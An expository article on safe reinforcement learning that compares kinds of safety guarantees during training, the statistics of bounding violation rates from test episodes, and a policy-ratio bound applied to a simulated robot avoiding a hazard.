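# Certifying that a learning algorithm stays safe during training: guarantees compared with observed violations

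## What a promise of safety during training says

Safe reinforcement learning is machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error while keeping within a constraint. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to earn more of it, and nothing stops it from trying something ruinous along the way. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) traces discussion of the problem back at least to the 1990s. The problem became pressing once learned controllers began to run on physical machines. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) describes a literature that grew from tens of publications to over a thousand in a few years. Many papers claim that their methods are safe, and some include a theorem, but they use "safe" for promises that differ enormously in what they allow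 to happen.

### The robot and the hazard

*SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) uses a small example. A simulated robot that can drive and turn has to reach a goal within a time limit while avoiding a circular hazard in the way. It already has a cautious route around the hazard, which takes about 14 steps on average, and should now learn to arrive sooner. The quickest route to the goal runs straight through the hazard, so getting faster means moving closer to it.

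The rule by which the robot chooses its actions is its *policy*. The rule usually involves chance, so that the same situation can lead to slightly different turns, and learning changes the rule. One trial of a policy, from the start to the goal, the hazard or the time limit, is an *episode*. A *training run* is one complete execution of the learning algorithm, from the first policy to the last, and contains many episodes. The *constraint* is that the robot does not touch the hazard, and a contact is a *violation*. (Cloete and colleagues also count running out of time as a violation, which matters only for reading their numbers.)

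### Safe afterwards, or safe all along

A robot may finish training with a policy that passes close to the hazard without touching it, but it may have hit the hazard four hundred times while learning how close it could go. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) distinguishes *safe deployment*, which concerns behaviour after training and tolerates violations before that, from *safe exploration*, which requires guarantees during training itself. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) separate the failures that are acceptable during learning from those that are not. A slow episode is acceptable because the robot will get faster, but contact with the hazard is not, so the constraint has to hold for the policy in every episode of the run.

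Most of the popular methods aim for safety at deployment, not during training. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tabulate which algorithms have a safety guarantee during training and which have one only after convergence. In the most popular category, about eighteen methods learn while acting in the environment, and one of them has a guarantee during training. Zheng and Ratliff (2020), in *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a system without a model of the environment has to learn safety by trial and error, and the errors come early. The labels are also inconsistent. Zheng and Ratliff describe a well-known method, constrained policy optimization, as safe during learning in one passage and as only approximately safe after enough learning in another. Wachi and colleagues' table lists the same method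 as having no safety guarantee.

A test of the final policy can completely miss differences in safety during training. In *safe-control-gym*, Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) compared several learning controllers on balancing a pole on a moving cart. After training, three of the controllers designed for safety satisfied the constraints about equally well. But the two that started with a rough model of the cart needed far less training data to reduce their violations than the one that started without a model.

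A learner can also get through training without violations and still end up with an unsafe policy. Some methods keep training safe by having a supervisor override the learner's dangerous proposals. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, point out that with some of these methods the policy never learns to be safe by itself. If the supervisor needs resources that exist only during training, such as heavy computation, the robot has to be deployed without it and is then unsafe. Their algorithm penalises the learner whenever a backup policy has to step in, so that the final policy doesn't need the backup.

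A learner can also avoid violations during training by learning from recorded data, where it takes no actions, or in a simulator, where its actions don't affect the real robot. Both methods postpone the problem, because someone must eventually run the new policy on the real robot, and that first episode also needs a safety justification.

### Four claims that share a word

A safety claim about any phase usually takes one of four forms. The right-hand column shows what each form would allow our robot over 1,000 episodes.

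| Claim | What must hold | What 1,000 episodes may contain |
|---|---|---|
| Limited expected cost | The average cost per episode stays below a limit d | Any number of contacts, provided the average cost stays within d |
| Limited violation probability | Each episode has a chance of at most ε of a contact | At ε = 0.01, up to 10 contacts on average |
| Clean run | The whole run has no contact, with probability at least 1−δ | At δ = 0.01, no contacts in at least 99 of 100 runs, and no limit on the remaining one |
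| Hard guarantee | No contact occurs under any circumstances | None |

The standard setting for limited expected cost is the *constrained Markov decision process*. A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical model of step-by-step decisions, in which the next state depends on the present state and action. The constrained version adds a cost $c_t$ at each step $t$, say 1 when the robot touches the hazard and 0 otherwise, and requires of a policy $\pi$ that

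$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later costs count for less. This is a statement about an average, and averages hide how the harm is spread. Imagine that episodes continue after a contact. One policy grazes the hazard for a single step in every tenth episode. Another drives in and sits there for ten steps in every hundredth. Without discounting both cost 0.1 per episode, yet the chance of a contact is 10% under the grazing policy and 1% under the other.

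Cloete and colleagues object to the constrained formulation because many applications need a limit on the probability of a violation, and a limit on expected cost does not supply one. The objection is fair as a criticism of common practice but too strong as a general statement. Wachi and colleagues recall that the probability of at least one violation never exceeds the expected number of violations, so an undiscounted limit of 0.01 on the expected number of contacts also limits the probability of a contact to 0.01. Wagener and colleagues show that if a contact can happen only once per episode, the two formulations become the same problem, although their version keeps the discount. The discount matters because, with γ = 0.9, a contact at step 21 counts for about a ninth of a contact at the start.

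A limit on the probability of violating a constraint needs to specify whether it applies to each time step or to the whole episode. Brunke and colleagues rank safety levels from constraints that a method only encourages to constraints that it guarantees. Their middle level requires each constraint to hold with a given probability *at each time step*. If a robot avoids a hazard with probability 0.99 at each of an episode's 21 steps, and the steps are independent, it avoids the hazard throughout the episode with probability 0.99²¹, or about 0.81, so a 1% risk per step amounts to a 19% risk per episode.

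By the same multiplication, a small risk in each episode can make a violation somewhere in the run almost certain. If every policy in a run has a violation probability of exactly 0.01, the expected number of violations over 1,000 episodes is 10. If the episodes are also independent, the chance of no violation is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. A 99% chance of a clean run would require a risk of about 1 in 100,000 per episode, a thousand times lower. A customer who is told that each policy is "99% safe" could therefore wrongly conclude that training will probably pass without an accident.

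Theorems about whole training runs can be misread in a similar way. Zheng and Ratliff call an algorithm "δ-safe" if, with probability at least 1−δ, every policy it executes keeps its average cost within the limit. Wendl and colleagues prove, under stated assumptions, that with probability 1−δ the expected cost stays within budget in every episode. Both guarantees cover the whole run, but they limit average costs, so individual episodes can still exceed the limit. With a budget of 0.01 contacts per episode, for example, the robot could touch the hazard ten times in 1,000 episodes without contradicting either theorem.

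Krasowski and colleagues reserve the term "provably safe" for hard guarantees that hold in both training and operation. The methods they survey check each action against a model before the robot carries it out. For our robot, the check would compute every place the robot could end up after a proposed turn, allowing for the worst skid, and would reject the turn if any of those places led unavoidably to the hazard. The check may reject harmless actions, but it never allows a dangerous one, provided that the model covers everything the real system can do. In their experiments with a pendulum and a quadrotor, for which they could supply such a model, all the methods of this kind were safe. The approach can't be used without such a model. Practitioners also often weaken the constraint to "legal" or "passive" safety, which excuses violations that others make inevitable. Under this weaker constraint,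 the guarantee would still hold if somebody pushed the hazard into the robot while it stood still, even if that destroyed the robot.

### Two probabilities

The symbols ε and δ both stand for small chances of something going wrong and are easy to confuse. The *violation probability* ε is the chance that one episode under a given policy breaks the constraint. The *failure probability* δ is the chance, over the random data a statement is based on, that the statement is false.

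Two hypothetical learning algorithms are each run 100 times, with 1,000 episodes per run. With the first, every policy in every run touches the hazard in 1% of episodes. With the second, 99 runs have no contacts, but in the remaining run an unlucky early sample produces a wrong map, and the robot drives into the hazard in every episode. Each algorithm causes about 1,000 contacts in 100,000 episodes, so either could be called 99% safe. Someone with a sturdy robot might accept the first algorithm's occasional contacts, but someone who will do only one run, near people, faces a 1% chance with the second that the promise fails for the whole run.

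Many certificates need both ε, the limit on the probability of a violation, and δ, the maximum chance that the procedure gives a false limit. Cloete and colleagues ran their cautious starting policy for around 10,000 episodes and concluded that its violation probability was at most 0.9% per episode, with δ set to one in ten million. The tiny δ makes that limit more trustworthy but doesn't make the robot safer. The same episodes would have supported a lower ε with a larger δ.

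Inconsistent notation adds to the confusion. Wagener and colleagues write δ for the tolerated chance that the policy fails, which is ε here. Cloete and colleagues write β for the probability that their guarantee fails. Even when δ does mean the probability that a guarantee fails, it can cover different stretches of training. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) studies reinforcement learning in which people's judgments supply the reward. It proves that, with probability at least 1−Tδ, every executed policy satisfies the constraints, where T is the number of updates. At δ = 0.001 and 1,000 updates, this bound is zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing. A 99% guarantee for the same run needs δ = 0.00001.

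### Certificates, bounds and slack

A *certificate* consists of a statement that a constraint holds to a stated degree, the proof or data behind it, and the assumptions on which it rests. Brunke and colleagues state that safety guarantees can come only from what the formal description of the problem assumes. The assumptions of Wendl and colleagues' theorem include noise of a known kind, known limits on how sharply the robot's dynamics can change and on how complicated they can be, error bands that contain the truth, and a cautious policy that is already safe. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) promises safety throughout learning with high probability, under "regularity conditions". If a condition fails on the actual robot, the theorem is still true but no longer applies to that robot.

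Certificates also differ in when their bounds are available. A *prior bound* is an upper limit on a policy's violation probability that can be stated before the policy is run. A *posterior bound* is an upper limit computed from test episodes of that policy. Neither term is meant in a Bayesian sense here. Safe exploration needs prior bounds because collecting the data for a posterior bound exposes the robot to the hazard. If the true risk is 1%, a test of 1,000 episodes would result in about ten contacts.

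The difference between a valid bound and the true value is its *slack*, which can be large, as Cloete and colleagues' experiment shows. Their prior bound for a new policy starts at the cautious policy's 0.009 and rises as the new policy is allowed to differ more from the cautious one. Once the new policy may raise the probability of any action by about a quarter, the bound is 1, which rules out nothing. Posterior bounds from 1,000 test episodes stayed at around 0.025 over the same range.

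The 0.025 is also a loose bound. At the start of the range, the policy being tested is the cautious one, for which the larger sample had already given a bound of 0.009. These two bounds for the same robot and the same behaviour differ almost threefold, mostly because one test was ten times longer than the other.

Comparing a promise with a record of violations also requires checking their units. Yuan and colleagues report the fraction of time that a controller spends in violation. A robot that touches the hazard for one step out of 21 in every episode would score under 5% on that measure, but its per-episode violation probability would be 100%. A bound far above the observed rate may be valid but loose. If the observed rate is clearly above the bound, then an assumption failed, the data were among the unlucky cases that δ allows for, or the two numbers measured different things.

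A promise of safety during training raises two questions. The first is whether the data and assumptions available before each new policy runs can justify the promise. The second is why the number of contacts people count differs so much from the number promised.

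## What a count of violations can establish

Suppose the robot stops learning and repeats one fixed policy for $n$ episodes, touching the hazard in $k$ of them. The observed rate $k/n$ estimates the violation probability ε, but a safety claim needs an upper limit that ε exceeds only if the test was unusually lucky. The usual ways of computing this limit treat the episodes as independent trials with the same ε. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), which tests policies supplied by outside vendors as sealed programs, explains that a simulator can meet this condition by starting every episode from a freshly drawn state, with freshly drawn noise, so that nothing carries over. A real robot with a draining battery meets the condition only roughly, and a robot that keeps learning between episodes doesn't meet it at all, so tests of many successive policies need separate treatment.

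### A clean test

If each episode has a chance ε of a contact, the chance of $n$ episodes without one is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. The upper limit is the value of ε at which a clean test would have had only a small chance δ:

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n = \delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \varepsilon = 1-\delta^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/0.05) is almost 3, so as a rule of thumb, $n$ clean episodes give a limit of $3/n$ on ε. After 1,000 clean episodes the limit is 0.0030, because if ε were any larger, fewer than one in twenty tests like this would come out clean.

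The 95% means that the procedure has at least a 95% chance of producing a true upper limit, whatever ε is. It does not mean that ε has a 95% probability of being below 0.0030, because that probability would also depend on how likely different values of ε were beforehand.

Requiring more confidence raises the limit slowly, because the limit depends on δ only through its logarithm. Cloete and colleagues set δ to one in ten million, which is 500,000 times stricter than 0.05, but with 1,000 clean episodes this would raise the limit only to 0.016. Halving the limit, by contrast, takes twice as many episodes.

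Even a policy safe enough to be certified will often fail the test. If the true ε is 0.001, a third of the limit, the robot has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 episodes without a contact. For a 95% chance of passing, a developer needs a policy with an ε of about 0.00005, which is 58 times lower than the limit a clean test would establish.

### Four limits from the same record

The same reasoning works when there are violations. With $k$ contacts, the limit is the ε at which $k$ or fewer contacts would have had probability δ:

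$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\varepsilon^j(1-\varepsilon)^{n-j}=\delta.$$

This is the one-sided Clopper-Pearson limit. Software solves the equation by computing the 1−δ quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters $k+1$ and $n-k$. Three contacts in 1,000 episodes give an observed rate of 0.003 and a limit of 0.0077.

Statisticians call this method "exact", a name that *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) finds slightly misleading. The method has some slack even without cautious assumptions, because its *coverage*, meaning how often the limit or interval is correct over repeated tests, is at least 1−δ at every sample size but often higher. In a test of 1,000 episodes, the lowest possible limit is 0.0030, so for a policy with ε below that, the limit is correct every time, not 95% of the time.

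Hoeffding's inequality uses less information. It applies to the average of any independent quantities between 0 and 1, and a violation record, with its zeros and ones, is just one example. The probability that the average falls short of its expected value by $t$ or more is at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. Setting that equal to δ gives

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{k}{n}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

At $n = 1{,}000$, the square root is 0.039 regardless of the number of contacts. With no contacts, the limit is therefore 0.039, thirteen times the exact limit.

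Hoeffding's limit is so loose here because the inequality has to hold for the most variable data possible, which are outcomes split evenly between 0 and 1, with a variance of 0.25. A record with contacts in 0.3% of episodes has a variance of about 0.003, some eighty times smaller, but the formula doesn't use the variance. At ε = 0.01 the true chance of 1,000 clean episodes is about 1 in 23,000, so a clean record is very strong evidence against that value. Hoeffding's inequality only guarantees that the chance is at most 82%, which is too weak to rule the value out. The limit also shrinks with $1/\sqrt{n}$, whereas the exact limit for a clean record shrinks with $1/n$. Certifying a rate of at most 0.003 takes about 1,000 clean episodes by the exact method and about 166,000 by Hoeffding's. The two limits are much closer when the observed rate is near one half. With 500 contacts in 1,000 episodes,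 the exact method adds 0.026 to the observed rate and Hoeffding's adds 0.039.

The empirical Bernstein bound puts the variance back in by estimating it from the data. Its one-sided form is

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{k}{n}+\sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)},$$

where $\hat\sigma^2$ is the sample variance. The last term covers the possibility that the sample makes the data look steadier than they are. A clean record has a sample variance of zero, so only that term remains, and the limit is 0.0086 at $n = 1{,}000$. With 50 clean episodes the term is so large that the bound is no better than Hoeffding's.

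Student's t interval is the one most experimenters know. Its upper limit is the average plus about 1.65 estimated standard errors at this sample size. The formula is exact if the individual values follow a normal distribution, and roughly right if there are enough values for their average to be close to normal. It works poorly for zeros and ones with very few ones. If 1,000 episodes contain no violations, the estimated standard error is zero and so is the limit, which would mean that the robot can never touch the hazard. If ε is really 0.001, this happens in 37% of tests, so a nominal 95% limit is correct only about 63% of the time. GS and colleagues reject the Wald interval, which is nearly identical but based on the normal distribution, because it fails in the same way near zero.

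| Method | What it assumes beyond independence | Valid at every sample size | Limit, no contacts | Limit, three contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson | Yes-or-no outcomes with one fixed ε | Yes | 0.0030 | 0.0077 |
| Empirical Bernstein | Values within a known range | Yes | 0.0086 | 0.016 |
| Hoeffding | Values within a known range | Yes | 0.039 | 0.042 |
| Student t | Normally distributed values, or a large enough sample | No | 0 | 0.0058 |

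*(All limits are one-sided, at 95% confidence, for 1,000 episodes.)*

For counting violations, there is little reason to use anything but Clopper-Pearson. The looser bounds are useful for quantities that aren't yes-or-no, such as the average reward, for which GS and colleagues switch to Hoeffding, or an average cost. The Hoeffding margin grows with the range of the quantity. Suppose an episode has 21 steps and each step in contact adds 1 to the cost, so that an episode's cost lies between 0 and 21. The margin is then 21 times as wide as for a yes-or-no outcome, and 1,000 episodes without any contact show only that the average cost is below 0.81. Clopper-Pearson gives a tighter bound indirectly. It puts the chance of any contact in an episode at no more than 0.0030, and contact adds at most 21 to the cost, so the average cost is at most 0.063. The t interval is reasonable for quantities like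 the average time to the goal, or for results averaged over repeated whole runs.

### Stopping at a good moment

All of these limits assume that the tester fixed $n$ in advance. Most people would look at the results while running 1,000 episodes, and many would stop early if the results looked good or continue if they didn't.

Suppose a robot's true ε is exactly 0.003, and a tester recomputes the exact limit after every episode and stops once it drops below 0.003. The tester can first stop after 998 clean episodes, and a run that clean has a 5% probability, which matches the limit's nominal error rate. After one contact, the next chance to stop comes at around episode 1,580, and after two, at around episode 2,100. By episode 2,100 the probability of a false certificate has risen to about 9.4%, and it reaches nearly 11% at the stopping point for three contacts. If the tester has no deadline,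 a false certificate is certain eventually.

Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, prove that this defect is general. A fixed-$n$ guarantee says that, for each $n$, the interval is correct with probability 1−δ. A tester who may stop at any time needs the interval to be correct at every $n$ simultaneously with probability 1−δ. They show that for the usual kinds of interval, including Clopper-Pearson and Hoeffding, if δ is small enough, there are true values for which the probability of being correct at every $n$ is zero. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm. The width of a fixed-$n$ interval shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, but the running average's largest deviations from the true value shrink slightly more slowly, so the interval keeps missing the true value.

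One repair is to divide δ among the looks. The tester decides beforehand when to look and how much of δ each look gets, with a total of no more than δ. If the tester looks every 1,000 episodes and gives each look half of the remaining δ, the portions shrink as fast as the evidence grows, so even an endless clean record never brings the limit below about 0.0007. Kueffner and colleagues prove the general version of this failure and recommend portions that shrink more slowly, for instance in proportion to 1/k² for the kth look.

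A *confidence sequence* gives a limit that is valid after every episode, no matter how the tester decides when to stop. One way to construct it is to bet against each candidate value $q$ of the violation probability. The bettor starts with a capital of 1 and, before each episode, uses the earlier outcomes to assign a probability to each possible outcome. After the episode, the capital is multiplied by the probability the bettor assigned to the actual outcome, divided by that outcome's probability under $q$. If $q$ is the true value, the game is fair, so by Ville's inequality the capital has at most a probability δ of ever reaching 1/δ. The tester therefore rejects every $q$ against which the capital reaches 1/δ, which is 20 when δ is 0.05. The remaining values make up the confidence sequence.

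For a clean record the arithmetic is short. A bettor who starts out treating all values of ε as equally plausible has, after $n$ clean episodes, a capital against $q$ of

$$\frac{1}{(n+1)(1-q)^n}.$$

At $n = 1{,}000$ this reaches 20 for every $q$ above 0.0099. The freedom to stop at any time therefore roughly triples the limit, from 0.0030 to 0.0099. With a better opening guess, where the bettor starts as if about a hundred clean episodes had already happened, the limit falls to 0.0054. The guess must be fixed before the test. A poor guess makes the limit looser, but the guarantee still holds.

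### Savings in model checking

These methods have been compared most thoroughly in statistical model checking, where a program simulates a system to estimate the probability that the system reaches some state. The systems are Markov decision processes with unknown transition probabilities. The program estimates the probability of each step and combines the estimates, so it has to divide δ among hundreds or thousands of them. Because the program may visit unsafe states freely, the comparison tests the statistical methods but not safe exploration.

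Meggendorfer and colleagues calculated that replacing the customary Hoeffding intervals with Clopper-Pearson intervals, with no other change, cuts the number of samples by a factor of 1.20 to 1.44. That is a small gain beside the thirteenfold difference in the robot's limits, but they calculated it for a transition taken half the time, where Hoeffding's inequality performs best. Using knowledge of the system's structure saved much more. If a state has only two possible successors, one estimate gives both probabilities, and if the outcome from a state is already certain, the program doesn't need to estimate anything there. All the improvements together reduced the samples needed for the same precision on nine benchmark problems by factors of 2 to 134, with the largest reduction from 61,140 samples to 455.

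Kueffner and colleagues also studied programs that keep sampling until the answer is precise enough. Most existing tools of this kind use the whole of δ at every look, so their correctness proofs are invalid. The one sound method they knew of divides δ correctly on paper, but a bug stopped its code from doing so, and they rewrote it. They ran 320 combinations of benchmark model and method ten times each, with a limit of two minutes per run, and counted samples. On average, the rewritten older method needed 50 times as many samples as the best method on each model. Their own leading method, a confidence sequence that bounds the final answer directly, needed 1.3 times as many. Switching from the older method to this one therefore reduces the number of samples by a factor closer to 38 than to the 50 in the paper's headline. Not all of that reduction comes from the statistics, because their programs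 also update the solution after every sample instead of in batches, which steers the sampling towards the states that matter.

Researchers could not find a case in which the existing tools based on Hoeffding's inequality reliably gave wrong answers. The inequality is so loose that it compensates for the error in the proof. A tool can therefore have an excellent record even though its guarantee is invalid, and that record can't be used to predict what would happen if someone replaced Hoeffding's inequality with a tighter interval.

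### Failures too rare to count

No choice of interval avoids the $3/n$ rule, which requires an impractical number of test episodes when the tolerable risk is very small. A 99% chance of completing 1,000 episodes without a violation requires a risk of about 1 in 100,000 per episode, as calculated in the previous section. Showing that a single policy meets this limit takes about 300,000 test episodes without a violation, 300 times the length of the run.

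Aircraft software must meet far stricter limits. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A system that just meets it fails about once in 10 billion hours, so one copy would have to run for 1.14 million years on average before failing. Testing ten thousand copies in parallel would shorten the wait to 114 years, but budgets rarely allow more than ten copies. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets the requirement would take about 30 billion hours of testing without a failure.

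The two NASA researchers also examine the ways engineers hope to avoid such tests. One is to extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs. The researchers fitted a trend to a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the required reliability, and finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. Another way is to test faster than real time. This helps with systems that receive an input once a month, but it helps much less with a flight controller, which handles ten or more a second.

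Redundancy can make failures much rarer, but how much rarer depends on whether the redundant parts fail independently, which takes too long to test. Suppose three teams separately write the same program and the three versions vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, and the system runs once a second, the chance of a wrong vote within an hour is about 1 in 100 million. Without independence, it could be as high as 1 in 100. Checking for independence requires observing how often two versions fail together, and these joint failures are as rare as the system failures that take too long to observe. If joint failures occurred once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would most likely show none, and the versions would look independent. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, in which joint failures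 were much more common than independence predicts.

Cars pose the same problem at a less extreme level of risk. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. Their human benchmark is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports their result that demonstrating a match at 95% confidence would take 275 million miles without a failure. The $3/n$ rule gives the same figure, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need about twelve and a half years, and a single death would lengthen the test. Other claims require far more driving. Kalra and Paddock put the requirement at hundreds of millions and sometimes hundreds of billions of miles, which would take existing fleets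 tens or even hundreds of years.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) reports a RAND Corporation estimate that it takes 5 billion miles to show that automated cars are 20% better than human drivers. The paper objects that this estimate and similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo rest on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection is correct, for the same reason that the t interval fails on a clean record, but addressing it does not reduce the required mileage here. A fleet that is 20% better than the human benchmark would have around 44 fatal crashes in 5 billion miles, enough to make the normal approximation tolerable. An exact calculation raises the required mileage by about a quarter.

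Another reply is that mileage is never the only evidence of a car's safety when it goes on the road. In a December 2025 message to a system-safety mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher who had reworked the problem with colleagues argues that we should ask how much the driving adds to the confidence already justified by the design and earlier checks. Strong claims are still hard to prove this way, and the final confidence depends heavily on the initial one. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, also concludes that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be scientifically justified. Still, the earlier evidence can be substantial. The robot with the hazard in its way has thousands of recorded episodes of its cautious route, which can justify some initial confidence in a new policy that differs only slightly from that route.

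## Bounding a new policy's risk by its closeness to a safe one

Cloete and colleagues first test the policy that follows the robot's cautious route, which serves as the *base policy*. They then keep a new policy close to it by limiting how much more likely the new policy may make any action than the base policy does. The test results and this limit together give a prior bound on the new policy's violation probability.

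### Testing the base policy

The test comes from the *scenario approach*, a method that Calafiore, Campi and Garatti developed in control theory. In the general method, an engineer chooses design values that satisfy a constraint in each of $N$ randomly sampled scenarios, and a theorem gives an upper bound on the chance that the design fails in a new scenario. The bound is looser when the engineer has more values to choose, because a flexible design can fit the sample too closely.

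Here each scenario is an episode with a score, which is negative if the robot touched the hazard or ran out of time. The only value chosen is the highest threshold that all $N$ scores reach, which is the worst score. The theorem limits the chance that the next episode scores lower. The worst score in the sample lies above the lowest-scoring fraction ε of all possible episodes only if none of the $N$ episodes fell in that fraction, which has probability $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. So with probability at least $1-(1-\varepsilon)^N$, at most a fraction ε of new episodes will score below the sample's worst. If every episode in the sample was safe, the same limit applies to violations.

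Setting this probability equal to δ gives the formula for a clean test from the previous section. If $k$ episodes contain violations, the scenario approach discards them and gives the equation for the Clopper-Pearson limit. With a single value to choose, the scenario approach is therefore the same as the exact binomial count, and only the sign of each score matters.

Cloete and colleagues do not report how many violations they used to calculate the base policy's limit, ε_base = 0.009. Solving the equation for that number, with 10,000 episodes and δ = 10⁻⁷, gives about 45, an observed rate of 0.0045. About half of the limit is therefore a margin for the extremely high confidence level. At 95% confidence, the same number of violations would give a limit of 0.0058.

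### Extending the bound to other policies

The *policy ratio* ρ is the largest factor by which the new policy may raise the probability of any action in any state:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)\le\rho\,\pi_{\text{base}}(a\mid s)\quad\text{for every action } a \text{ and state } s.$$

At ρ = 1.05, if the base policy takes an action 10% of the time, the new policy may take it at most 10.5% of the time. The new policy may not take any action that the base policy never takes. The bound ρ can't be below 1, because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1 under both policies.

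For episodes of at most $T$ steps, the theorem is

$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}}\le\varepsilon_{\text{base}}\,\rho^{T}.$$

Cloete and colleagues prove it by following sets of states forward in time, but following whole episodes is shorter. The probability of one particular episode is the probability of its starting state, multiplied at every step by the probability that the policy picks the action and the probability that the action leads to the next state. Both policies face the same starting states and the same physics, so these factors cancel when we divide one episode's probability under the new policy by its probability under the base policy:

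$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(\text{episode})}{P_{\text{base}}(\text{episode})}=\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(a_t\mid s_t)}\le\rho^{T}.$$

No episode becomes more than $\rho^T$ times as likely. Adding up the probabilities of the episodes that contain a violation gives the theorem.

The proof doesn't require knowing the physics, as long as the physics stays the same. If the physics or the starting states change by at most a known factor, the proof still works with that factor multiplied in.

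The proof also shows why one test is enough for a whole training run. The inequality is deterministic, so the guarantee can fail by chance only if the test wrongly concludes that the base policy's violation probability is at most 0.009. If that conclusion is correct, the bound holds for every policy within the ratio. The learner can change its policy thousands of times, using earlier results in any way to choose the next one, and the failure probability for the entire run is still one in ten million. Testing each policy separately would require dividing δ among the tests.

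The bound's weakness is that it grows exponentially with the episode length $T$. To keep the bound at 0.01 with $T = 21$, a policy may raise the probability of any action by only half a percent. Cloete and colleagues therefore shortened the episodes. They had the robot choose an action ten times less often than the simulator's default, and they cut the time limit from the 100 steps used to train the base policy to 21, since the trained policy needed only about 14 on average. Without the first change, the limit would have been 210 steps, and a bound starting at 0.009 would have reached 1 at ρ = 1.023. However, a robot that acts less often reacts more slowly, and a tighter time limit turns slow episodes into violations, which raises ε_base.

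They chose a time limit of 21 because it allowed the largest ρ before the bound reached 1. If they compared time limits on the same episodes they used to get ε_base, they picked the most convenient of up to 100 statements. That normally calls for a correction, but here even the full correction raises δ only to one in 100,000.

### Keeping the learner within the ratio

At each step the robot chooses a forward force and a turning speed. The base policy computes a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each from the sensor readings, and then draws a value from that normal distribution. For one of these quantities, the largest ratio between the new distribution and the base distribution is

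$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{base}}}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}\exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_{\text{new}}-\mu_{\text{base}})^2}{2(\sigma_{\text{base}}^2-\sigma_{\text{new}}^2)}\right),$$

provided that $\sigma_{\text{new}}$ is smaller than $\sigma_{\text{base}}$. The ratios for force and turning multiply. If the new distribution had a different mean but the same width, the ratio would grow without limit in one of the tails, so a new policy must vary its actions less than the base policy does.

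The formula shows that the bound allows little change. The last column of the table gives the largest change in mean turning speed that the bound allows if the force stays the same.

| Policy ratio ρ | Prior bound (T = 21) | Largest shift of the mean, in base standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0 |
| 1.005 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| 1.05 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| 1.12 | 0.097 | 0.11 |
| 1.25 | 0.98 | 0.21 |
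| 100 | 1 (no information) | 2.5 |

The bound is practically worthless by the time the average turn has shifted by a fifth of a standard deviation. Because that standard deviation is the base policy's own, a base policy that varies its actions more leaves more room for change. Cloete and colleagues therefore trained their base policy to stay fairly exploratory.

During training, a neural network produces a *task policy* that aims only to reach the goal sooner and ignores the ratio. Before each action, a step called the *projection* replaces the task policy's distributions with the closest ones that respect the ratio, and the robot draws its action from these. Closeness here means low Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. An ordinary desktop computer can compute the projection in milliseconds, and if the solver fails, the robot can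 use the base policy instead.

Projected PPO adapts proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common method that removes the incentive to change the policy too much in one update. Projected PPO measures the change from the projected policy that the robot used, rather than from the network's previous version as ordinary PPO does, so that the network doesn't drift towards proposals that the projection would undo.

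### The prior bound against the test results

Cloete and colleagues tested two task policies for 1,000 episodes at each of several values of ρ. The first was pre-trained without regard for the hazard and drives straight at the goal; the projection restrained it only during the test. The second was trained under the projection, separately for each value of ρ.

The posterior bounds for both policies stay at around 0.025 over the whole range where the prior bound climbs to 1. At ρ = 1.12, where the prior bound is roughly 0.1, the average time to the goal fell from 14.0 steps to 13.7, so the user would have to accept a guarantee ten times weaker to make the robot 2% faster. Larger gains in speed came only at ratios where the prior bound is meaningless. At ρ = 100, for example, the formula gives 9 × 10³⁹.

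At ρ = 100, the pre-trained policy's average path runs through the hazard, and violations are frequent. The policy trained under projection takes 12.0 steps on average, a 14% improvement on the base policy, and its posterior bound is still 0.025. The pre-trained policy's average is lower, at 11.3 steps, but it covers only successful episodes and so excludes those that ended in the hazard.

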